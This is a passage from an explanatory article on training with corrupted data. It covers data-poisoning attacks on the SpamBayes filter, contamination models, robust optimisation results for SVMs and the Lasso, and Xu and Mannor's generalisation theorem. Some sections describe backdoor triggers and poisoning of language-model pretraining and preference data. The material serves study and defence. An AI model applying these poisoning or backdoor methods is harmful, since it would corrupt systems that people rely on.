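# Learning from corrupted or adversarial data: robustness theorems, poisoning experiments and the data behind generative models

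## What it means for training data to be corrupted

A learning algorithm turns a collection of examples into a model, and its usual guarantees assume that the examples are a fair sample of the data the model will later be used on. Real collections often aren't, because people mislabel things, instruments drift, and attackers sometimes plant examples on purpose, which security researchers call data poisoning. Researchers who study learning from corrupted data try to determine how much harm such faults can do and which algorithms keep the harm small. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats a curator's mistake and a deliberate attack as cases of one problem, contamination. This is reasonable for worst-case theory, because a bound that holds against every possible corruption also covers the accidental ones.

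### Loss and the generalisation gap in a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues worked out how to poison SpamBayes, an email filter that had over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns from a training set of n messages already labeled as spam or legitimate. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. For a filter, the simplest choice is 1 for a misfiled message and 0 for a correctly filed one, so the largest possible loss, M, is 1.

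The average loss over the training set is easy to compute, but the user cares about the expected loss, which is the average over all the mail that might still arrive and can't be computed exactly. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. If a filter misfiles 2% of its 10,000 training messages and 5% of later mail, the gap is about 3 percentage points. Standard theory bounds the gap by assuming that old and new messages come independently from the same source. Corruption breaks that assumption, so a filter can fit a poisoned training set perfectly and still do badly on clean mail.

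The mechanism is visible in SpamBayes's arithmetic. Each word w gets a raw spam score

P(w) = a / (a + b),

where a is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain w, and b is the same share for the legitimate messages. Take 5,000 messages of each kind, and suppose the word "tender" occurs in 2 spam messages and 18 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.10. Now an attacker sends 100 spam messages containing "tender", and the filter retrains on them. The score rises to about 0.85. Had the word been a hundred times as common in both kinds of mail, the same 100 messages would have moved it only from 0.10 to 0.14. Planted data have most leverage where honest data are thin.

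### Three powers of corruption

One kind of corruption can change every example, but each only slightly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, add a disturbance δ_i to each example and cap the total, for instance by requiring ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c. Earlier work had capped each disturbance separately, which allows the worst disturbance on every example at once. Xu and colleagues think this makes the resulting classifier too cautious.

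A second power is the ability to change a minority of the training data in any way. The fraction of the data that is corrupted is called the contamination rate, η. If η = 0.01, an attacker can change 100 messages in a set of 10,000 to contain anything. This is the setting of robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when a fraction of the data is arbitrary.

The third kind of corruption is the insertion of a fixed number m of examples. For any one training set this is just a contamination rate of m/(n + m), but the distinction matters as the training set grows. A hundred planted messages are about 1% of ten thousand and 0.0001% of a hundred million. At the lower rate, a guarantee stated in terms of η limits the average damage to almost nothing, yet the damage on a particular input need not shrink. In SpamBayes, for example, if a word never occurs in honest mail, the share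 b is zero and the word's raw score is 1 however much honest mail there is. The filter then pulls that score towards a neutral starting value by an amount that depends on how many training messages contain the word, not on their share of the total.

The share of data that is corrupted depends on what is counted. In one of the attacks by Nelson and colleagues, the planted emails were 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset.

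Statisticians have two standard models of the fraction η. In Peter Huber's model, from 1964, the data come from a mixture

(1 − η)D + ηN,

where D is the clean source and N is a source of the attacker's choosing. The attacker can add bad points but cannot see or remove good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger adversary. First n examples come from D; the adversary then inspects them all, removes up to ηn, and puts arbitrary points in their place. For a mail archive, Huber's attacker is a stranger who sends junk to the address. The strong one has broken into the archive and can delete exactly the messages that would have taught the filter most. Neither needs a large η to ruin a naive method, since a single sufficiently extreme value drags an ordinary average as far as the attacker likes.

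Seeing the data first helps an attacker less than one might expect, at least in principle. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) showed that it makes no fundamental difference when the attacker can only add points. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended this result to every type of corruption in a broad framework, including replacement. Suppose an algorithm works on n examples against an attacker who commits to a plan before seeing the data. To handle an attacker who sees the data first, it is enough to collect a larger sample and run the algorithm on a random subset of size n, because the attacker cannot know which examples the subset will contain.

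In the general bound, the size of the larger sample grows as the fourth power of n, with further factors. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) studies the problem of testing the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. In some cases of this problem, n examples suffice against an attacker who adds points without seeing the data, but roughly n^(4/3) are necessary against one who sees the data first. Keeping a dataset secret therefore gives some protection, but it does not make an impossible task feasible when data are easy to obtain.

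### Two aims

An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything or make it misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. Nelson and colleagues carried out both kinds of attack on the same spam filter, restricted to messages that the filter would always learn as spam.

The dictionary attack raises the spam filter's average error. Each planted email contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, which raises the spam score of nearly every ordinary word. With 101 such emails added to 10,000, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The focused attack targets a single message. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid sends spam full of words the bid will probably contain, such as the names of the company, its products and its staff. In tests with 300 attack emails against a 5,000-message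 inbox, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

The second attack is targeted poisoning, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines as causing errors on a specific set of clean inputs. The paper distinguishes this from a backdoor, where the model learns from the training data to link a pattern, the trigger, to an output the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

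Targeted attacks can also make a model accept what it should reject. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe a spammer who takes the words of a future sales pitch, rearranges them into an innocent message, and sends that first. A filter that looks only at single words learns that these words are harmless and lets the real pitch through.

The attacker's aim matters for defence because it affects what the victim can notice. A large rise in average error shows up in routine accuracy figures, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) observes, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A test set of ordinary mail will almost never contain the rival's bid, and will contain a secret trigger only by chance.

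Corrupting training data differs from fooling a finished model, which NIST calls evasion and places at deployment, after training has ended. For example, a spammer who swaps a suspicious word for a synonym is trying to get past the filter without changing it. A backdoor involves both stages, since someone must plant an association with a trigger during training and someone must later supply that trigger. NIST therefore lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, although the attacker would not need to supply a trigger that ordinary users happen to type.

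### The order of moves

Much of the theory rests on who acts first. Robust optimisation means choosing the model whose loss is smallest under the worst allowed change to the data. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, write it as

min over h, max over (δ_1, …, δ_n) in Δ, of Σ l(h, z_i + δ_i),

where h is the model, the z_i are the observed examples, l is the loss and Δ is the set of allowed disturbances. The model comes first and the worst data second. (Their own notion, algorithmic robustness, needs no attacker: it asks that a new example have nearly the same loss as any training example in the same cell of a fixed division of all possible examples.)

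Poisoning runs the other way. In the game that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, set out, a clean dataset appears, the attacker studies it and adds poisoned points, and the defender trains on the union. They let the attacker add points but not alter existing ones, on the ground that systems constantly take in new reviews and user feedback, while changing stored data would require a break-in. After some approximations the attacker's problem becomes

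max over D_p, min over θ, of (1/n) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p),

with D_c the clean points, D_p the poisoned ones, θ the model and L the total loss.

Whichever of the attacker and the learner moves second has the advantage. Suppose there are two models and two poisons, and each poison gives a different model loss 1 and the other model loss 0. If the learner chooses a model first, the attacker can pick the poison that gives it loss 1, but if the attacker chooses first, the learner can pick the model with loss 0. In general, the loss when the attacker moves first (the max-min value) never exceeds the loss when the learner moves first (the min-max value), so swapping the order gives an upper bound on the loss that poisoning can cause. Steinhardt and colleagues use this swap to compute their bounds.

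The real attacker wants high loss on clean future data, while the algorithm minimises loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data it was given. To bound the attacker's damage with a single formula, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that loss on the clean training points is close to loss on new data, and that the defender's removal of outliers does little harm to the clean part. Robust optimisation, which hedges against nearby data, can repair only some kinds of corruption. It can help if every observed message is a slightly blurred copy of a true one, because the true message lies in the neighbourhood it protects. It doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces a message with a different one, because no small neighbourhood of the new message contains the old one.

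"First" here refers to the trained model, not to the algorithm. Barreno and colleagues describe games in which the defender always commits to a learning procedure before the attacker acts, and they assume the attacker knows the procedure. Steinhardt and colleagues make the same assumption, since secrecy about the method is unreliable protection.

### How language and image models get their data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. This loss has no maximum M unless someone imposes one. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss over a very large general corpus, most of it from the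 web. Post-training then uses much smaller curated sets, such as example answers to imitate and judgements of which of two answers is better. Image generators commonly learn from captioned pictures. The algorithm adds noise to a picture, and the loss measures how badly the network estimates that noise when given the caption.

Data can be poisoned at each stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list malicious documents during collection, and poisoned instructions and preference data during post-training. They also warn that "poisoning" alone is too loose a word, because people also use it for tampering with documents that a trained model looks up while answering. Such tampering doesn't change the model's weights and belongs with altered inputs.

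Nobody can check a pretraining corpus by reading it. At 300 tokens a minute, eight hours a day, one person would need about 19,000 years to read a trillion tokens, and current models train on several times that. Software therefore sorts the text, and people read only samples. In a hand-labelled dataset, an attacker may control a picture while somebody else decides its label. Web text lacks this safeguard because whoever writes a page supplies both the context and the "right" continuation. Huber's formula also requires a clean source D, but the web was full of spam, jokes and falsehoods before anyone tried to poison a model, so it is unclear what D would be.

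Each power of corruption can serve either aim:

| Power | Raising average error | Changing behaviour on chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every example | Faint noise on training images lowers accuracy on clean ones | Faint changes to training images, with correct labels, make the model misread one chosen picture |
| Arbitrary change to a fraction η | Dictionary emails making up 1% of a filter's training mail | False labels on examples from one subgroup, in proportion to its size |
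| Fixed number of inserted examples | One extreme value ruins an ordinary average | A few hundred documents plant a backdoor in a language model |

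## Theorems on small perturbations of every example

Robust optimisation comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and design, where the numbers that go into a calculation are often slightly wrong. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, gave the min-max problem its general form. The planner knows only that the data lie in an uncertainty set U, and minimises the worst cost over U. Any side condition, such as a limit on the stress in a beam, must also hold for all data in U. Unlike stochastic programming, an older approach, this does not require a probability distribution for the data, which planners often have no good way to get.

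### Uncertainty sets

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's example is a cantilever arm, a frame of thin bars anchored at one end. They designed it to carry one planned load as stiffly as possible and scaled its compliance (how much it gives under load) to 1. An unplanned load a tenth as strong could then push the compliance above 3,360. For the robust design they chose U to be an ellipsoid containing the planned load and every load up to a tenth of its strength. The new arm had a compliance of 1.0024 under the planned load, about a quarter of one per cent higher than before, and at most 1.003 under the small ones. They attribute this to the large set of nearly optimal designs that such problems have. Ordinary optimisation gives a design on the edge of that set, where a small change in the data can be ruinous, while robust optimisation gives one further inside. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming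 problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000) they studied 90 problems from a standard test collection and again found that robust solutions were almost optimal.

The shape of U determines whether the problem can be solved efficiently. A linear problem with an ellipsoidal set remains tractable, but some quadratic problems become intractable when U is an intersection of several ellipsoids. The shape also affects how cautious the solution is. A. L. Soyster's method from the 1970s let every uncertain coefficient take its worst value at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim replaced this with a budget that allows at most Γ of the k uncertain coefficients to deviate. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) shows that if the deviations are independent and symmetric, the robust solution violates its constraint with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2k).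 For 100 coefficients and a budget of 30, that is about 1.1%, so planning for 30 deviations is nearly as safe as planning for 100, as long as nobody coordinates them.

The survey also includes a portfolio test using 300 months of returns on ten assets. Solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes, while solving eight exact probabilistic versions took about 5.2 hours. The exact solutions were slightly better on the original data. After random errors of up to 2% were added to the returns, at least one robust method beat them every time, though this was a single random trial.

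### The support vector machine

Xu and colleagues brought the idea of a shared budget to classification. A support vector machine separates two classes with a straight line, or with a plane when there are more than two features. Let the label y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let the score of a message x be w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). It is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it grows by 1 for every unit the score falls short. The machine minimises

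c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)),

where ‖w‖, the norm, is the length of w. (Textbooks usually square the norm, which changes only the value of c that gives a particular solution.) The first term is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that practitioners add because it reduces overfitting. On the usual account it works by keeping the model simple.

Xu and colleagues proved that the penalty has another reading. Suppose no line separates the two classes in the training set. Then the formula above has the same solutions as a problem with no penalty but with an adversary:

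min over (w, b), max over ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c, of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i − δ_i) + b)).

The proof starts from any fixed w and b. Moving an example by a distance d changes its score by at most d‖w‖, because ‖w‖ is the steepest rate at which the score can change. The hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so movements whose distances add up to c raise the summed loss by at most c‖w‖.

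The adversary can also reach this limit. Since no line separates the data, at least one example lies on the wrong side of the current line, where its loss grows at the full rate as it moves farther from the line. If the adversary uses the whole budget to push that example directly away from the line, the loss rises by exactly c‖w‖. The two bounds are therefore equal for every w and b, so the two problems are the same.

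With a budget of 0.2 and weights of norm 5, the worst case adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the summed loss. An observed loss of 40 becomes 41 in the worst case, whether the training set has a hundred examples or a million. A classifier with weights of norm 3 and an observed loss of 40.3 has a worst case of 40.9, so it is the robust choice even though it fits the observed data slightly less well.

The budget limits the total movement across all the examples, but the worst case moves only one. An adversary who may move a single example by up to c therefore produces the same penalty as one who may divide c among all of them. Capping each example separately is much harsher. To allow every way of dividing a total of 0.2, each cap must be 0.2. With 10,000 examples, the total movement can then reach 2,000, and the penalty in the numerical example can grow from 1 to as much as 10,000.

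The condition that no line separates the data is necessary. If every example is on its correct side with a score of at least 1.3, the first 0.3 of any drop in score adds no loss, and the same budget can raise the loss by only 0.7. For separable data, c‖w‖ is therefore only an upper bound on the damage. Separable data are common because many support vector machines draw curved boundaries by first mapping the data into a space with far more dimensions. Under one popular mapping, the Gaussian kernel, the data are always separable. The budget then limits movement in the new space, but Xu and colleagues show that under mild conditions a small movement of the original input is also small there.

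The budget can use measures of distance other than ordinary length. If the size of a movement is its largest change in any one feature, the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute weights. In general, the penalty uses the dual norm ‖w‖*, which is the largest change in score that a movement of size 1 can cause.

Xu and colleagues present robustness as the reason why regularised machines do well on new data. The equivalence alone does not support this, because two formulas being equal does not mean that one explains the other, and the step to new data needs a further argument about the generalisation gap. In practice, the equivalence helps in choosing the penalty. Someone who knows that one sensor is noisier than another can enlarge the uncertainty set in the direction of the noisier sensor and derive the matching regulariser. The paper also suggests splitting the training set in half and treating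 one half as a perturbed copy of the other, to estimate the size and direction of the perturbations.

### The Lasso and its zeros

The Lasso predicts a number, such as a house price, from many features, and it usually gives most of them a weight of exactly zero. Put the inputs in a table X with one row per example and one column per feature, and the true values in a list y. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary add an error δ_j to each column j, with ‖δ_j‖ ≤ c_j. This suits data in which each feature comes from its own instrument with its own known error. They proved that the worst-case problem is equivalent to minimising

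‖y − Xw‖ + Σ c_j|w_j|,

which is the Lasso when all the c_j are equal, except that the Lasso usually squares the first term. Again this changes only the coefficient.

The argument is the same as before. An error in column j shifts the list of prediction errors by w_jδ_j. This shift has length at most c_j|w_j|, so the list's length can grow by at most the sum of these amounts. The adversary achieves that sum by choosing each column's error so that its shift points in the same direction as the existing prediction errors. If the list has length 10, the weights are 3, −2 and 0, and every c_j is 0.5, the worst-case length is 10 + 0.5 × (3 + 2 + 0) = 12.5. The equality holds for any data, without a separability condition.

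The robust interpretation also explains why some weights are zero. Suppose the part of column j that lines up with the target and the useful features has length 0.3, and the adversary may change the column by up to 0.5. The adversary can then erase that part. What remains is at right angles to the target and the useful features, so it cannot improve the prediction. Weight on column j brings no benefit in this case, while a model that ignores the column is unaffected by any change to it. The robust solution therefore gives column j zero weight and keeps weight only on features that stay useful under every allowed error.

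The zeros mostly disappear under a different uncertainty set, in which the square root of the sum of squared changes to the whole table is at most c. The penalty becomes c times the ordinary length of w, as in ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. The adversary now changes features with small weights only slightly, so those weights add little to the penalty. With weights 3 and −2, adding a third weight of 0.1 raises the length of w by about 0.001 but raises the sum of absolute values by 0.1.

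The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the same explanation of why the Lasso's solutions are sparse. But Xu and colleagues assume nothing about how the data arose, so their argument identifies features that survive small errors, and these may not be the ones that determine house prices.

### Moving a whole distribution

An adversary can also reshape the data as a whole. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set around the observed data. The most common set uses the Wasserstein distance. Picture the n examples as n piles of sand, each with weight 1/n. To turn them into another distribution, someone has to carry the sand, and the p-Wasserstein distance is

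(average of distance^p)^(1/p),

for the cheapest way of carrying it. The uncertainty set is a ball: every distribution within some radius ρ of the data.

The exponent p controls how far a small share of the data can move. Moving a share τ by a distance D uses up τ^(1/p) × D of the radius ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 1, a thousandth of the data can move by 100 units. With p = 2 it can move by about 3.2, and in the limit p = ∞ no part of the data can move by more than 0.1. An and Gao, in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, describe this freedom as the main difference from ordinary robust optimisation, where each example has to move as a whole. Wasserstein and ordinary robust optimisation coincide at p = ∞.

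If the adversary has too much of this freedom, the worst-case squared error is infinite. At p = 1, the adversary can move a share τ of the data a distance ρ/τ. The loss on that share grows with the square of the distance, so the average loss grows like τ × (ρ/τ)² = ρ²/τ, which increases without limit as τ shrinks. The worst case is finite for p ≥ 2.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, worked out that worst case for every p from 2 to infinity. It equals

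max over t of (1/n) Σ (|y_i − w·x_i| + t_i‖w‖*)²,

where t_i is how far example i moves, and the t_i must satisfy (average of t_i^p)^(1/p) ≤ ρ. At p = 2 the formula reduces to the square of the root-mean-square error plus ρ‖w‖*. With a suitable choice of distance, this is the Lasso in its unsquared form. At p = ∞ every example moves by the full ρ, which is adversarial training: fitting a model to the worst version of each input within a fixed distance. Two methods with separate histories turn out to be the ends of one family.

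To see how the ends differ, suppose four examples have prediction errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, with ‖w‖* = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The ordinary mean squared error is 7. Under adversarial training it becomes 9.25. At p = 2 it becomes about 9.9, because the adversary moves the badly fitted example by 0.94 and the others by only 0.19. Training therefore gives the most weight to the example the model fits worst, which is harmful if that example is a planted outlier.

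Stefansson and colleagues also proved how fast the error falls, assuming that the true values follow a linear rule plus bell-shaped noise. If the radius shrinks roughly like 1/√n, the error on the training inputs falls at the same rate, or like 1/n when few features matter and the features aren't too strongly correlated. The rates are the same for every p, and the radius can be set without knowing the noise level. Such small radii matter in practice. Early work on these methods made the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, but An and Gao note that this gives overly conservative bounds that get worse as the number of features grows.

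Outside linear models, most of the exact equivalences become approximations. For smooth losses and a small radius ρ, the worst-case loss is close to the ordinary loss plus ρ times the typical size of its gradient, which measures how sharply the loss responds to a small change in the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses this result to train language models on preference judgements by adding the gradient term to the loss. According to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), another common shortcut is to let the adversary choose any distribution, including those outside the ball, and penalise its distance from the data distribution.

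Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) showed in *Understanding Adversarial Training* that training a neural network on altered inputs is a form of robust optimisation, with a small ball around each input as its uncertainty set. Finding the point in the ball with the highest loss is intractable in general, so they take one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and train on the result. This roughly doubles the training time. One step may miss the worst point, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the loss is small throughout the ball. It is also mainly meant to resist evasion rather than poisoning.

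### Changed labels and added examples

In all these results the adversary moves inputs but does not change labels. Shaham and colleagues keep the original label on every altered input, and Stefansson and colleagues set the cost of changing a label to infinity. A single false label can do more damage than the whole budget allows. For example, the earlier support vector machine has norm 5 and a budget of 0.2, and an example that scores 3 on its correct side has a loss of 0. Flipping its label raises the loss to 4, whereas permitted movement can add at most 1. To raise the loss to 4 by moving the input, an adversary would have to shift it by 1.2, six times the budget.

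The adversary must be limited in some way, because data that an adversary can disturb without limit carry no information, as Ginodi (2010) points out in *Gaussian Robust Classification*. These theorems limit how far the adversary can move each example, whereas a poisoner is usually limited in how many examples they can corrupt.

If a poisoner has only perturbed inputs, by a total distance of at most c, the clean data lie within c of the observed data. The model's summed loss on the clean data is then at most its observed loss plus c‖w‖, which is the quantity that training minimised. This bound holds whether the poisoner or the learner moved first. However, it doesn't limit how large that quantity is, and inserted examples can make it very large for every good model.

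Suppose a good filter has a summed hinge loss of 40, and 20 of the honest messages are newsletters that it scores at −3, well on the legitimate side. An attacker inserts 100 copies of such a newsletter, labelled as spam. Each copy adds 4 to the good filter's loss, raising the total to 440. A second filter treats the other mail in the same way but scores these newsletters at +1. Its loss is 0 on each planted copy and 2 on each of the 20 honest newsletters, so its total is 40 + 40 = 80. The penalty c‖w‖ is around 1 for both filters, so training picks the second.

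Robustness to small movements of every example doesn't even imply robustness to the loss of one. A learning algorithm is stable if deleting one training example barely changes the resulting model. Support vector machines are stable, but Xu and colleagues proved that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be. The Lasso is such an algorithm. It protects against a small error in every entry of a column of the data, but its solution can still change markedly when one row, or training example, is deleted.

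A larger perturbation radius doesn't solve the problem. Stefansson and colleagues calculated the radius beyond which the best robust model has all its weights at zero and so ignores its inputs. They also found that when there are more features than examples and the radius is very small, the best robust model fits every training label exactly, including any false ones.

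## Xu and Mannor's theorem on robustness and generalisation

The equivalences for the support vector machine and the Lasso did not show that robustness leads to good performance on new data. Xu and Mannor argued that it does, first in a 2010 conference paper and then, with full proofs, in a 2012 journal article. Their argument was that a new example usually resembles some training example, so if the model's loss hardly differs between similar examples, its loss on new data can't be far from its loss on the training set.

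### The definition and the bound

To make "similar" precise, divide the set of all possible examples into K cells that don't overlap. An example includes its label, so a cell can be set up to hold only spam or only legitimate mail. A learning algorithm is (K, ε(s))-robust if, for every training set s, every training example s_i and every possible example z in the same cell as s_i,

|l(A_s, s_i) − l(A_s, z)| ≤ ε(s),

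where A_s is the model that the algorithm produces from s and l is the loss. Cells that contain no training example are exempt. The value of ε(s) may vary with the training set. A classifier whose boundary runs far from every training example will have a smaller ε(s) than one whose boundary passes close by.

For example, suppose a spam filter gives every message within some distance of a training message the same verdict as that message. Suppose also that the cells are smaller than this distance and that all messages in a cell have the same true label. In any cell that contains a training message, the filter is then either right about every message or wrong about every message, so ε(s) = 0.

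The theorem assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution μ and that every loss lies between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected loss − average training loss| ≤ ε(s) + M·sqrt((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The counting term, meaning the square-root term with its factor M, reflects how far the number of examples in each cell may differ from the number expected under μ. With M = 1, K = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.12. If the filter just described misfiles 2% of its training messages, then with 95% confidence it misfiles at most 14% of new ones. Raising the confidence to 99.9999%, by lowering δ to one in a million, increases the counting term only from 0.118 to 0.119, because nearly all of it comes from K.

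### The proof

Let μ(C_i) be the probability that a new example falls in cell i, N_i the number of training examples in that cell, and a_i the model's average loss on new examples there. The expected loss is the sum of μ(C_i)·a_i over all cells. Replacing each true probability with the observed share N_i/n of training examples gives a hybrid quantity, the sum of (N_i/n)·a_i. The proof bounds the hybrid's distance from the training loss, then its distance from the expected loss.

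The hybrid gives each cell the same weight as the training loss does, so the two differ only in the losses inside the cells. Robustness means that the loss on any example in an occupied cell is within ε(s) of the loss on each training example there, so the two differ by at most ε(s).

The hybrid and the expected loss use the same losses but different weights. They differ by at most M times the sum of |N_i/n − μ(C_i)|. Suppose three cells have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% but hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the training examples. The differences add up to 0.2, so the error is at most 0.2M. (In fact it is at most 0.1M, because the excess in one cell equals the shortfall in the others and no loss is negative. Xu and Mannor do not use this saving.)

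What remains is to show that the sum is probably small. The counts N_1, …, N_K follow a multinomial distribution, like the tallies from n rolls of a loaded die with K faces. A known result, the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, gives

Pr(Σ |N_i/n − μ(C_i)| ≥ λ) ≤ 2^K · exp(−nλ²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem. The sum of the differences is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any group of cells exceeds its true probability. The factor 2^K arises because any of the 2^K groups might have this largest excess.

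The proof does not depend on how the algorithm works or how many parameters the model has. But as Xu and Mannor stressed in 2010, neither K nor the cells may change with the training set, because cells drawn around the examples would not have multinomial counts. *COMPLEX* (2026), which applies the theorem to a method for classifying data by their topological shape, therefore fixes the size of its cells before drawing the sample. One can still prepare a division for every K in advance and pick the best one afterwards. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K(K + 1)/δ), which barely changes the figure of 0.12.

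The same argument shows that, for all models at once, the expected loss is at most the counting term plus the average, over the training examples, of the worst loss in each example's cell. Choosing the model that minimises this average is a robust optimisation problem in which the cells are the uncertainty sets.

### The cost of dimension

Small cells keep ε(s) low but make K large. If an input is three numbers between 0 and 1, cubes of side 0.1 divide the space into 1,000 cells, or 2,000 with two labels. With ten numbers there are 10 billion cubes. For n = 100,000 the counting term is then about 372, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term back to 0.12 would take a trillion examples. Cubes of side 0.5 would reduce K to 1,024 in ten dimensions, but two inputs in the same cube could then differ by half the full range in every coordinate, and few useful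 models have nearly equal losses on such inputs.

Xu and Mannor acknowledge that, for the support vector machine and the Lasso, their bounds grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, whereas older bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension grow linearly. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way, and it is small for straight boundaries. The robustness argument uses only the fact that the loss changes gradually, not that the boundaries are straight.

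The comparison with older bounds is different for other algorithms. The robustness bound still applies to networks with no limit on their number of units, whereas the older bounds don't because these networks have an infinite VC dimension. For classifiers that keep a margin around their training examples, Xu and Mannor's bound improved on a standard one by a logarithmic factor, and the proof took half a page. For majority voting within fixed regions, an error of order sqrt(K/n) is known to be the best possible.

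### Algorithms that meet the definition

Most of the paper's examples use the same argument. If the loss changes by at most c(s) per unit of distance, then cells of diameter γ give ε(s) = c(s)·γ. The main task is then to show that training cannot produce a model whose loss changes very steeply.

Xu and Mannor consider the support vector machine that minimises c‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss. Setting all weights to zero makes this sum exactly 1, so the minimiser must have c‖w‖² ≤ 1, and the length of w is at most 1/√c. With a straight boundary and cells of diameter γ, ε(s) is then γ/√c. For example, c = 0.25 and γ = 0.1 give 0.2.

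The same comparison with zero weights works for the Lasso. The sum of its absolute weights is at most A/c, where A is the average of y² and c is the penalty coefficient, so ε(s) = (A/c + 1)γ. The 1 is added because the target value y can also vary within a cell.

In a neural network, let α be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit and β the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies. Each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most αβ, so a network of d layers has ε(s) = (1 + (αβ)^d)·γ. This value depends strongly on depth but not on the number of units per layer. With α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, ε(s) is 1,025γ, so the cell width γ must be less than 1/1,025 for ε(s) to be below 1.

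The last example is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. If all data lie within a distance B of the origin, PCA with d directions has ε(s) = 2dγB. PCA is notoriously sensitive to outliers, but Xu and Mannor remark that this does not contradict the result, because those outliers lie far from the origin and the result assumes bounded data. A more basic reason is that the definition concerns how the loss varies from point to point after PCA has found its directions, so an outlier that has already changed those directions does not violate it.

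### Exceptions, quantiles and dependent data

A few training examples often lie close to a classifier's boundary, where a small movement changes the verdict. Pseudo-robustness allows for them by requiring the condition on losses to hold for only n̂ of the n training examples. The bound becomes

(n̂/n)·ε(s) + M·((n − n̂)/n + sqrt((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)).

If 97,000 of 100,000 examples satisfy the condition with ε(s) = 0, the earlier figure of 0.12 rises to 0.15. Pseudo-robustness also helps when the data space is unbounded, since a finite number of small cells can't cover it. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses pseudo-robustness to exempt inputs outside a bounded region.

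Exemption affects only the comparison of losses. The algorithm still trains on the exempt examples, and they may have shaped the model everywhere else, so they can't simply be read as the corrupted ones.

Xu and Mannor also proved a theorem on quantiles, which comes closer to addressing outliers. They argue that when a sizeable share of the data is arbitrary, the average loss is a poor measure of quality and the median or another quantile is better. The β-quantile of the loss is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least β. If λ is the counting term without its factor M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the β-quantile on new data lies between the (β − λ)-quantile and the (β + λ)-quantile of the training losses, give or take ε(s). In the running example, the median loss on new data lies between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the training losses. This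 bound does not depend on the largest possible loss M, so a few enormous losses do not loosen it. The theorem still assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and Xu and Mannor left algorithms that remove outliers to future work.

They also relaxed independence. In a Markov chain each example depends on the one before it, as successive positions of a robot do. Their result covers chains that forget their past at a guaranteed rate: after T steps, wherever the chain started, its distribution contains a fixed part of weight at least α. The gap is then at most

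ε(s) + M·(2T/(αn) + sqrt(2T²(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(α²n))),

where the expected loss refers to the chain's long-run distribution. The square root is T/α times as large as before. A chain with T/α = 2 therefore needs about four times as many examples for the same bound. This covers dependence that fades by itself, but not an attacker who chooses the next example after looking at all the others.

### Weak robustness

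In the abstract of their 2012 paper, Xu and Mannor call robustness "a fundamental property that is required for learning algorithms to work". They base this claim on Theorem 8, which concerns a different and weaker property.

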